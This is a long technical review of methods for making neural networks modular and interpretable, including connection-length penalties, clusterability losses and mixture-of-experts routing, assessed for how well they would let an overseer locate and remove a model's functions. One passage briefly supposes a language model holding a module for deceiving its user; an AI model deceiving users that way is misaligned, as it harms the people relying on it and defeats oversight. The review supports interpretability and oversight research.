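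The experiment should also measure how long the search takes, since a map might help most when an overseer has no reliable localizer. On a sheet of 384 units, an overseer could switch off one 4 × 4 block at a time and cover the whole sheet in 24 trials instead of 384. This would work poorly on an ordinary network, where each block would contain a mixture of functions, but the overseer could first group that network's units by how similarly they respond and switch off one group at a time, which would also take about 24 trials. Topographic training would save effort only if its blocks matched the functions better than those groups did.

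## Penalizing long connections

In most topographic networks, a unit in one region can connect to units anywhere in the next layer, so even a well-organized region may still be heavily connected to the rest of the network. Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, penalizes each connection in proportion to its length. This should cause units that work together to move close to each other and lose their connections to other units.

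The idea comes from research on evolution. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) simulated the evolution of small networks that had to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel "retina" contained certain patterns. When selection favoured accuracy alone, the networks reached a modularity score of 0.18. When it also favoured short connections, they reached 0.42 and were slightly more accurate. But penalizing the number of connections had a similar effect, so modularity in a network with a length penalty may come from having few connections rather than short ones.

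### The penalty and the swaps

Liu and colleagues space the units of each layer evenly along a line and stack the layers at a vertical distance y. A connection between position x in one layer and position x′ in the next has the length d = |x − x′| + y. The training loss is

total loss = task loss + λ(Σ d · |w| + Σ y · |b|)

where w stands for the weights, b for the biases and λ for the strength of the penalty. If all units in a layer had the same position, every connection would be equally long, and the formula would reduce to the L1 penalty. This is a standard penalty on the sum of the parameters' absolute values, and it pushes unneeded weights towards zero. A fair test of the length penalty therefore compares it with L1 as well as with ordinary training.

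Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each parameter a little at a time, so it is bad at moving a function from one place to another. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, each pair at positions 0 and 1, with y = 0.1. The network has learned to send the left input through the right hidden unit to the left output, and the right input through the left hidden unit to the right output. If all four weights are 3, each connection has length 1.1 and the total penalty is 4 × 3 × 1.1 = 13.2. Swapping the hidden units' positions while keeping their weights would shorten every connection to 0.1 and reduce the penalty to 1.2, without changing the output. Gradient descent would have to make this change by gradually switching each hidden unit from one input to the other. Halfway through, each unit would respond to a mixture of both inputs and the task loss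 would probably rise, so training can get stuck with the long connections.

Every 200 training steps, the algorithm takes the units with the largest total weights in each layer. It tries swapping each one with every other unit in the layer and keeps the swap that shortens the wiring most. Each swap also affects later training, because the penalty is now smaller for the strong connections, which have become short, than for the long ones that remain.

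### Reading a network by eye

One of Liu and colleagues' tasks was to compute two formulas from four inputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)
y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The two formulas share no inputs. After training, a drawing of the network with thicker lines for larger weights showed two separate sub-networks, one leading from x₂ and x₄ to y₁ and the other from x₁ and x₃ to y₂. So few connections survived that Liu and colleagues could write out what the network computed. For example, it approximated x² as −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), where σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the units' activation function. The approximation is rough, giving 0.98 at x = 1 but only 0.83 at x = −1.

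Another network learned the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One of its layers had a single active unit, whose activation closely followed the quantity under the square root. An inspector could have found this intermediate step just by looking at the network.

A third network learned addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. Its drawing had three branches, and removing one reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch. Each branch probably supplies evidence that the others lack. Liu and colleagues instead compare the branches to voters in a majority vote, but a vote among three should usually give the same result without one of them. The drawing showed that the branches were separate, but measuring how much accuracy depended on each one required the ablation.

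The details of these wiring diagrams are also unstable. Adding random noise of about one millionth to the starting parameters changed the final wiring considerably, although the branches stayed mostly in the same places. An overseer therefore could not reuse a labelled diagram after the developer retrained the model.

### Modularity scores and accuracy

Liu and colleagues measured modularity with Newman's method, which looks for the grouping of units with the highest score

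Q = (1/2m) · Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) · δᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of unit i's connections, and m is the total connection strength in the network. The factor δᵢⱼ is 1 if the two units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Q is the share of connection strength inside groups, minus the share expected by chance. The table gives averages over five training runs. The transformer in the last row has two blocks and must infer a slope from one example, then apply it to a new number.

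| Task | Q, ordinary | Q, L1 | Q, length penalty and swaps | Performance, ordinary → length penalty and swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 | loss 0.0052 → 0.0074 |
| Distance formula | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 | loss 0.00012 → 0.0013 |
| Addition modulo 59 | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 | accuracy 100% → 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 | accuracy 98.5% → 98.2% |
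| Small transformer | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 | loss 0.00008 → 0.00018 |

An L1 penalty alone produced about four fifths of the increase in modularity on the two independent formulas, about a sixth on the digits, and none on the transformer. The length penalty matters most in the networks that most resemble practical ones, but those networks also ended up with the lowest modularity scores. The loss on the distance formula rose about elevenfold, though from a very low level.

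The score of 0.581 also shows a problem with the measure. Q can't exceed 0.5 for a division into two groups, so the algorithm must have divided the first network into at least three, although a person sees two independent halves.

*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a recurrent network, which feeds its hidden units' activations back into itself at each step. The network had 400 hidden units on a 20 × 20 grid and learned 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. About 100 units mattered for the tasks, and those with similar roles were closer together than in random rearrangements of the same units. With L1 alone, their positions looked random, as expected, since L1 ignores position.

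### Automated circuit discovery

A person can't read a large network by eye, so it matters whether the method also helps automated tools. Nainani (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks that classify handwritten digits. A circuit is a small part of a network that can do a particular job without the rest. Nainani looked for one that detects circles and one that detects straight lines.

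For circles, he paired pictures that differ mainly in a closed loop, such as an 8 and a 3. He patched activations from the 8 into the 3, one unit at a time, and kept the units in each layer that brought the output closest to the output for the 8. The table shows how far the circuit's output was from the full network's (lower is better) and the share of connections in the circuit, calculated from his sparsity scores.

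| Training | Output gap, circles | Connections in circuit, circles | Output gap, lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 13.7% | 7.12 |
| L1 | 2.34 | 4.5% | 1.38 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 3.7% | 1.69 |
| Length penalty, no swaps | 1.80 | 1.8% | 1.47 |
| Length penalty and swaps | 1.27 | 1.4% | 1.33 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training again comes from L1. For straight lines, the difference between L1 and the full method is well within the margin of error. The margins of error account only for the choice of test pictures, because Nainani trained one network per method.

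The smaller circuits are partly a result of how Nainani built them. His search keeps a fixed number of units per layer, so a network with fewer connections yields a circuit with fewer connections. The output gap has a similar weakness, because he didn't scale it by the size of each network's outputs, and a network with smaller outputs tends to have a smaller gap. The circle circuit's accuracy at telling 3s from 8s is a better indication, and it was 97.0% with the full method and 96.1% with L1.

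The search for circuits was only about 2% faster than on the ordinary network, though Nainani concludes that the method makes circuit discovery significantly more efficient. The swaps raised the memory needed for training by about half and made training take much longer.

### Navigation modules in MiniGrid

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, went further by detecting modules automatically and then intervening on them. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, to train agents in three small MiniGrid worlds: a 4 × 4 grid with two keys, one of them the target; a 4 × 4 grid with a goal and three moving obstacles; and a 3 × 3 × 2 version of the obstacle world. The network that chose the actions had two hidden layers of 32 units and received the positions of objects relative to the agent.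 The reward was 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so the average reward equals the success rate.

Their penalty is

λ · Σ log((d − s) · |w| + 1)

where d is the length of a connection and s is 0.95. Lengths run from 1 to about 1.41, so subtracting s makes the longest connections count roughly nine times as much as the shortest. The logarithm favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. With d − s = 1, two weights of 1 cost 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39 and a single weight of 2 costs log 3 ≈ 1.10, whereas L1 would charge the same for both. Soligo and colleagues also swapped units during training, deleted the smallest weights, and finished training without the penalty.

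They first looked for modules with the Louvain algorithm, a standard way of finding groups with a high Q. It begins with every unit in its own group and moves units between groups as long as Q rises. It then treats each group as a single unit and repeats the process. In neural networks, the algorithm tends to split a module that runs from input to output, because units connect only to adjacent layers. An input that feeds many units can also become the centre of its own group.

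Soligo and colleagues therefore left the inputs out at first and later added each one to the group it was most strongly connected to. Then they merged adjacent groups for as long as this raised the sum of two measures:

- Isolation is the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it, averaged over all modules. A module with a strength of 9 inside and 1 crossing its border scores 0.9.
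- Correlation alignment compares the modules with a second grouping, which the Louvain algorithm makes from the correlations between units' activations. The comparison uses the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance.

At a moderate penalty (λ = 0.05), these changes raised isolation from 0.70 to 0.92 and alignment from 0.28 to 0.57, averaged over the three worlds. These gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because the algorithm selects merges to raise these same scores. Alignment also measures only whether units respond together, not whether they affect the output in similar ways.

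In each world, the network developed sensible modules, one for each direction of movement. Each module linked the relevant coordinates to the matching actions. In the world with keys, both modules kept using the input that identified the target key, because both needed it.

### Switching the modules off

Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50, then watched the agent for 10,000 episodes. The table shows the share of the agent's moves along each axis in the three-dimensional world.

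| Module disabled | Up/down | Left/right | Forward/backward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 43% | 36% | 77% |
| Forward/backward | 41% | 53% | 6% | 40% |
| Left/right | 23% | 6% | 71% | 45% |
| Up/down | 6% | 23% | 71% | 53% |

Each module mainly controlled its own axis. Soligo and colleagues add that the share of moves ending in failure didn't rise, and conclude that the remaining modules could still make good decisions. But the episodes lasted longer, which spreads each failure over more moves, and the share of episodes ending in failure rose from 23% to between 47% and 60%. It's unclear from these data whether the other modules worked as well as before, because some agents may have run out of time instead of hitting an obstacle, and an agent that hardly moves along one axis can't reach every goal even if its other modules work well.

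Disabling a module this way is also a crude test, because each module includes the outputs for its own actions, and large negative parameters tend to suppress those actions whatever the rest of the module does. A more informative test is to reverse the sign of every parameter in a module. When Soligo and colleagues did this to the up/down module in the world with keys, 99% of the agent's moves were up or down, almost none of them reached the right key, and the success rate fell from 94% to 14%. The module must therefore help choose the direction of movement as well as the axis. Soligo and colleagues don't report the same interventions on groups of units in an ordinary network, though such groups might also specialize to some extent.

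The separation was weaker in a network with a lighter penalty and a success rate of 99%. Disabling its up/down module cut moves along that axis from 50% to 5%, but disabling its left/right module cut those moves only from 50% to 28%.

At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, average reward fell by 11.4% in the two-dimensional obstacle world, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the world with keys. Training took 17% longer, but the finished networks had 89–96.5% fewer parameters. A bigger worry for oversight is that stronger penalties made the agents in the obstacle worlds rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions, until they used only the goal's. A penalty on connections removes whatever contributes least to the reward, which could include information the system needs to act safely.

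The same training made a flaw visible in an agent that plays the video game Pong. Its simplified network had strong connections from the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always followed the ball, so the agent could track the paddle instead of the ball and would probably fail against an opponent who played differently. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the agent, with little loss of performance. They knew what to look for because earlier research had found this flaw, but it is a good example of an inspector finding a shortcut in a network's connections and the developer correcting it.

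### From drawings to language models

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that drawings are useful only for small networks and that they don't know whether their method works at larger scales. The MLP layer used earlier to illustrate TopoLoss, with 768 inputs and 3,072 units, has about 2.4 million weights. If training removed all but one in a thousand, a drawing of that layer would still have about 2,400 lines. Even in Liu and colleagues' two-block transformer, the drawing showed which units were active but not what they meant. Pairs of units encoded the model's inferred slope nonlinearly, and no single unit held it.

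Soligo and colleagues use the Louvain algorithm to find the modules. This step may well scale, since the algorithm's running time seems to grow roughly in line with the number of connections. Working out what the modules do is harder. The MiniGrid agents had at most six actions, so a module's effect on behaviour was obvious. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and no small set of tokens would identify a module for deceiving the user, for example.

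The most successful attempt to make language models readable through their wiring limits the number of connections, regardless of their length. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The models kept their performance on a task when everything outside its circuit was switched off, but did much worse when the circuit itself was switched off.

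One circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted, as an overseer would want to, that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. A very long list did cause the mistake, even in ordinary models of similar ability.

However, the search needs examples of the task. The parts of the nesting circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing what to look for. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes it as difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

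Software can do some of the interpretation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe when each weight matters, then tested the descriptions on new text. In a sparse model trained on children's stories, 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights had a description that held up reliably, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model of the same design. For Gao and colleagues' model, the figure was 15%. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description.

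None of these language models was trained with a penalty on connection length, so we don't know whether one would add any benefit beyond that of sparsity at this scale. It might make modules more distinct, as it did in the digit classifier. But it would be awkward to apply to a transformer's running list of numbers, because moving an entry to shorten its connections to one block changes the length of its connections to all the others.

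A developer can also build the separation into the architecture. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) describes a language model with 29 million parameters that limits how its attention heads exchange information. Keeping the heads fully independent reduced performance by 8%, and a looser restriction reduced it by 2.5%. This design guarantees separate channels without swapping, but the developer still has to find out what each head does.

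## Training a network to split into clusters

A length penalty creates separate groups only indirectly, by discouraging connections between distant units. A developer can instead divide the units into groups and penalize every connection between groups, whatever its length. This requires a measure of how cleanly a network divides, and the usual measure comes from graph theory.

### The normalized cut

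Researchers treat the network as a graph. Each unit is a node, and each connection is an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a strong negative connection counts as much as a strong positive one. In a convolutional network, each filter is a node, and the weight of the edge between two filters is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights that link them. A unit's degree is the total weight of its edges.

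The normalized cut of a division into clusters is

ncut = Σₖ cut(Cₖ) / vol(Cₖ)

where cut(Cₖ) is the total weight of the edges leaving cluster k and vol(Cₖ) is the total degree of its units. Suppose two clusters each have internal edges with a total weight of 8, and edges with a total weight of 2 join them. An internal edge adds to the degree of the units at both its ends, so each cluster's total degree is 2 × 8 + 2 = 18. The normalized cut is 2/18 + 2/18 ≈ 0.22. Two unconnected halves would score 0, and two equal halves of a thoroughly mixed network would score about 1.

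Without the division by total degree, the best cut would often separate a single weakly connected unit from everything else. If one unit in the example had edges with a total weight of 0.5, isolating it would cut less edge weight than separating the two clusters. But the normalized cut would be 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/35.5 ≈ 1.01, much worse than 0.22.

Even 64 units can be split in two in about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways, too many to try. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem. It gives each unit i a number xᵢ and minimizes

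Σ Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ dᵢxᵢ²

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between units i and j, dᵢ is the degree of unit i, and the upper sum includes each edge once. In the example, let x be +1 in one cluster and −1 in the other. Only the edges between the clusters contribute to the upper sum, which is 2 × 2² = 8. The lower sum is 36, and 8/36 ≈ 0.22 is the normalized cut again.

If x can take any values whose degree-weighted average is zero, the problem becomes a standard one in linear algebra that a computer can solve quickly. Strongly connected units get similar values. For more than two clusters, the algorithm gives each unit several values, then uses k-means, which sorts points into k groups around their averages. The result is usually a good division but not always the best one.

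### How clustered ordinary networks are

Filan and colleagues used this method to compare trained networks with shuffled versions that had the same weights in a random arrangement. The comparison matters because a network with few connections is easy to divide however those connections are arranged. Trained networks were typically more clusterable than untrained networks, and often more clusterable than the shuffled versions.

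*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the forerunner of their paper, traced this structure to learning. Networks trained on random data they couldn't learn did not become more clusterable, even after 1,000 passes through the data, unless pruning removed some of their connections. Networks did become more clusterable when the random data were easier to memorize.

A network can be more clusterable than its shuffled copies and still be far from modular. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues divided an image classifier into two clusters and found that only about 60% of the connection strength, measured by squared weights, stayed inside the clusters, compared with 50% for a random division (*Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, 2025, an earlier version of *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity*). *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson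 noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that ordinary training tends to miss modular solutions even when the task itself is modular.

Filan and colleagues also tried to increase clusterability during training. Their methods made small multilayer perceptrons more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, but this did not show that the clusters had different functions.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of units with specialized jobs in networks trained without any pressure to be modular. They divided each network by spectral clustering and compared each cluster's units in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. They called a group important if switching it off reduced performance, and coherent if its units responded to a shared feature of the input.

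The clusters were important more often than expected by chance, but on average they were not always more important than random groups. They were also reliably more coherent, though not with respect to image class. The neurons in a cluster might therefore respond to the same texture or shape without being the part of the network that recognizes dogs. Hod and colleagues reasonably suggest using the clusters to screen for groups worth studying. The evidence also shows that ordinary networks already have some specialization.

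### The clusterability loss

Golechha and colleagues use a simpler measure than the normalized cut, partly because training can optimize it directly. For a matrix of weights W between two sets of units, clusterability is

C = Σ Wᵢⱼ² · sᵢⱼ / Σ Wᵢⱼ²

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. The training loss is

total loss = task loss − λC

so training gains by moving weight inside the clusters. If a layer has two internal weights of 3 and two crossing weights of 1, C is 18/20 = 0.9. The formula in their first paper on the subject, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, did not square the weights. As printed, it would allow crossing weights of 1 and −1 to cancel out, making a mixed layer look perfectly modular.

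Golechha and colleagues tried to find good clusters before applying the penalty, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they used arbitrary blocks of equal size. This is convenient for an overseer, who knows every cluster's boundaries before training begins, though not what any cluster will do.

They tested the method on several kinds of network:

- For images, they used small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with four clusters.
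- For arithmetic, they trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It solved the task completely with every component almost perfectly clusterable, and apparently used the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer.
- For language, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, with the penalty on the matrices leading into and out of the MLPs' hidden units. In GPT-2, the incoming matrices could generally become more modular than the outgoing ones before performance suffered.

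The table shows clusterability in Pythia-70m before and after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

| Clusters | Expected by chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

With four or eight clusters, the original Pythia was no more modular than chance. Fine-tuning quickly made it more modular, so a developer may not have to train a model from scratch to split its MLPs into clusters.

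However, clusters with a score of 0.966 are more connected than the number suggests, because squaring makes small weights count for very little. With four equal clusters, there are three crossing weights for every internal one, so a score of 0.966 means that a typical crossing weight is about 11% as large as a typical internal weight. If the two sets of weights have similar distributions, about a quarter of the total absolute weight still crosses between clusters. That may be too much for the clusters to specialize, since Béna and Goodman's networks showed little specialization until far fewer connections remained.

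The image classifiers also show that the penalty can affect only a small part of a network. In the CIFAR-10 network, the clustered layer connects 64 units to 64 others, so it has 4,096 of the network's roughly 267,000 weights. Every cluster can still receive information from the whole picture through the preceding layer.

Golechha and colleagues reported in 2024 that the clustered image networks had a clusterability of 0.99 and performed about as well as ordinary ones. They gave an accuracy above 95% for every CIFAR-10 class. That would be surprisingly high for such a small network on new photographs (Truong and Hasson's ordinary networks reached 78%), so it is probably the accuracy on the training set. If so, the penalty doesn't stop a network from fitting its data, but the result is little evidence of how well the network generalizes.

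### Smaller circuits

Golechha and colleagues' most durable finding is that modular networks have smaller circuits. For each class, they repeatedly removed connections that didn't contribute to recognizing it. The effective circuit size is the share of the network's parameters that remained.

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the modular network's. The difference was 33% for aeroplanes and 90% for dogs. On MNIST, it averaged about 38% but was only 8–10% for some digits. In each CIFAR-10 network, the circuits contained about 1% of its parameters or less.

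A smaller circuit gives an analyst less to trace, but part of the reduction comes directly from the penalty. When a layer splits completely into four clusters, three quarters of its weights fall to zero, so the search can skip them. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary network with equally few strong weights. In Nainani's experiments with length penalties, a plain L1 penalty accounted for most of the reduction in circuit size, and the same could be true here.

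*Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* also argues that modularity should make it easier to find features with sparse autoencoders, because separate groups of units can represent fewer features in total. In superposition, features need only have nearly perpendicular directions, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Ignoring constants, 20 units allow e²⁰ ≈ 485 million directions, whereas two separate groups of ten allow 2 × e¹⁰ ≈ 44,000.

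This calculation assumes that each feature stays inside one cluster. Cutting the connections between clusters doesn't guarantee that, because two clusters can receive related information from earlier layers and together represent a single feature. The figures are also limits on how many features a layer could represent, and a real model may use far fewer. Golechha and colleagues left it to future work to train sparse autoencoders on modular models, so they don't know whether the features would be easier to find.

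### How the claim about specialization changed

The 2024 paper and the first version of the 2025 paper both claimed that the clusters specialized. The evidence came from the on-and-off tests, which linked one cluster to trucks, another to deer and a third to ships. The third cluster also helped with aeroplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues tentatively attributed this to the pointed front that ships, aeroplanes and birds share.

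In July 2025, the third version of the 2025 paper appeared under the more neutral title *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. It concludes that modular training makes circuits smaller but doesn't make clusters more specialized. That month, Golechha and colleagues also withdrew the 2024 paper, explaining that some of their interpretations were wrong and that the techniques didn't scale well.

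The main change was an added control, the ordinary network whose groups also specialized. Gemma, a language model from Google, was also fine-tuned on chemistry. Neither the modular version of Gemma nor the ordinary one had specialized clusters, and the modular one scored worse.

An arbitrary group might appear to specialize because, with three quarters of a layer switched off, the network may favour one answer whatever the picture shows. If it answers "truck" every time, it labels every truck correctly. Accuracy on trucks alone can't distinguish this bias from a working truck detector, so the test should also count how often the network mislabels other things as trucks.

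The GPT-2 results also need a different reading. Golechha and colleagues took examples that the full model predicted correctly, ran the model with only one of its four clusters at a time, and counted how many clusters failed on each example. Counts of one were more common in the modular model than in the ordinary one, and counts of four were less common. The main text of *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* treats these counts as the number of clusters an example needs, which would suggest that the clusters divide the work.

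But as the appendix explains, a count of one means that three clusters could each handle the example without the others. If three of the four clusters can each give the right answer, they probably aren't performing different functions. In the ordinary model, no cluster could handle about 30% of examples on its own, compared with about 1% in the modular model. The modular clusters were therefore more independent, but also more interchangeable. Some examples may have needed little from any cluster, since GPT-2's attention layers were still active.

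In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tested the clusterability penalty on a larger image task, ImageNet-100. They report that it reduced accuracy and that the clusters did not develop meaningful roles. It was a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully, but their result agrees with the revised claim.

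### Different measures find different modules

It is also unclear which units should be in the same cluster. Suppose units A and B in a digit classifier both respond to vertical strokes, while C responds to horizontal strokes. A affects the score for "1", and B and C affect the score for "7". Grouping units by what activates them puts A with B, but grouping them by what they affect puts B with C.

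Lange and colleagues measured this disagreement in 249 small networks trained on MNIST. They used four basic measures of similarity, each in a scaled and an unscaled form:

- whether two units' activations vary together across images;
- whether the same changes to the image affect both units;
- whether changes in the two units have similar effects on the network's output;
- whether the effect on the loss of changing one unit depends on the other.

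They then looked for the division with the highest modularity score Q for each measure. The first two measures led to similar clusters, and so did the last two, so the disagreement was mainly between the two pairs. Training reduced this disagreement slightly. Much of the agreement between the last two measures was already present in untrained networks, so it isn't good evidence that those clusters reflect learned functions.

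Golechha and colleagues' penalty acts on the weights of a single layer. Those weights alone do not determine what a unit ultimately responds to or how it finally affects the output, so even a perfectly modular layer could look disorganized when its units are judged by either property.

The modularity score Q can also rise when a network hasn't divided its task into more parts. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Lange and colleagues expected it to reduce modularity by spreading functions over more units, but it increased Q more than either of the weight penalties they tried. The number of clusters hardly changed, while the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another. Lange and colleagues suggest that this copying may explain why Filan and colleagues found more clusterable weights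 in networks trained with dropout.

### Separate groups with the same job

The clusterability loss rewards only separation between clusters. For example, a network could consist of four small classifiers that each recognize all ten classes, with a final layer that averages their answers. No connections cross between the classifiers before that layer, so their clusterability is 1, yet switching off any one of them would not remove any particular ability. Four classifiers that each recognized different classes would get the same score, so the clusterability loss doesn't favour either arrangement, though the task loss might.

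Complete separation can even be undesirable. Lange and colleagues point out that knowing what an object is helps to determine where it is, so two modules with different jobs may need to communicate. A penalty on all communication discourages this, and training may instead give each module its own copy of the information. Separate copies would be worse than a single shared one for an overseer trying to remove dangerous knowledge.

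Other pressures can favour specialization more directly. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) found that penalties on the weights made each task depend more on particular connections, mostly in the deeper layers. Béna and Goodman found more specialization when groups had few spare units, and Rossigneux and Haroun make groups compete for inputs. Cutting the connections between groups can make each group easier to study alone, but it doesn't by itself give the group an identifiable function.

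## Expert modules that specialize without labels

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. Developers adopted the design to save computation, and it is now common in very large language models. In standard models, the experts mostly don't specialize by subject. If each expert held the knowledge of one subject, an overseer could remove a subject by deleting its experts.

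### How the router chooses experts

The experts usually take the place of the MLP in a transformer block, while all tokens go through the same attention layer. Each expert is a small MLP of its own. For every token, a small trained layer called the router computes a score rᵢ for each expert i from the token's list of numbers x. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

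Only the K experts with the highest probabilities process the token. The layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs, Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

For example, if four experts have the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With K = 2, the output is 0.64 · E₁(x) + 0.24 · E₂(x), and the model doesn't run the other two experts. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token.

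An expert that happens to do well early in training can attract most of the tokens, learn more from them and attract still more. To prevent this, developers add a load-balancing loss, n · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ, where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to it. With four experts and K = 1, the loss is 4 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 1 if the experts are used evenly. If the router sends every token to the same expert with certainty, the loss is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

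### Why experts follow surface patterns

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents by the experts that a standard model's router favoured for them. The groups corresponded to kinds of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Tokens from a single document were spread over many groups. Earlier studies of other models had found similar patterns.

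The router makes a separate decision for each token, and nothing in the loss rewards it for sending a whole medical article to the same experts. Load balancing can even discourage this, because developers often compute the balancing loss over a small batch with only a few documents. If those are all about medicine, the loss still pushes the router to spread their tokens over all the experts. But small batches can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' standard model seems to have balanced its experts over a much larger batch and still sorted tokens by kind of word.

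An expert that specializes in prepositions is of little use to an overseer. Deleting it would damage the model's writing on every subject, and its knowledge of virology would be spread over many experts.

### One pool of experts per document

Wang and colleagues' own model, EMO, relies on documents usually keeping to one subject. During training, it averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document, and the experts with the highest averages become the document's pool. The router must then choose every token's experts from that pool. This requires only the boundaries between documents, not subject labels.

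Suppose a layer has four experts and a document consists of three tokens with these probabilities:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "enzyme" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "protein" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

With a pool of two, the document gets experts 1 and 2. A standard router with K = 1 would send "the" to expert 3, but EMO's router has to send it to expert 2. The experts that process medical text therefore also learn to handle the ordinary words in it, which helps them work without the other experts.

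The pool rule conflicts with load balancing when the balancing covers only a few documents. Training was unstable until Wang and colleagues balanced the experts over a larger and more varied batch. They also chose the size of each document's pool at random. In trial runs, this raised the full model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, to 38.1%, from 33.6% when every pool had 32 experts.

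EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, including a shared one, and eight are active at a time. Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model of the same design on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. The table compares their scores in per cent. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

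| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The two models performed similarly, but EMO did worse on four of the five measures, and on the same four in a smaller comparison with 130 billion tokens. The pool rule therefore probably lowers performance slightly, although Wang and colleagues describe the models as matched.

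### Keeping a fraction of the experts

Wang and colleagues tested whether EMO's experts could work in small groups. They ranked the experts by their average probability on sample questions from one subject area, such as physics or law, kept only the highest-ranked experts in each layer, and tested the reduced model on other questions from that area. EMO's average score on MMLU was 42.8% with all 128 experts, 41.4% with 32, 39.9% with 16 and 36.1% with eight. Since guessing scores 25%, the model with 16 experts kept about five sixths of its margin over chance. Across MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the standard model lost about 10 points with 32 experts and 15 with 16.

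A single prompt with a few worked examples was enough to choose good experts for EMO, whereas choosing them at random soon reduced its accuracy to chance. Small sets of experts did poorly on MMLU's "other" category, which mixes unrelated subjects. This would be expected if the experts specialize by subject, although Wang and colleagues also excluded this category from their averages.

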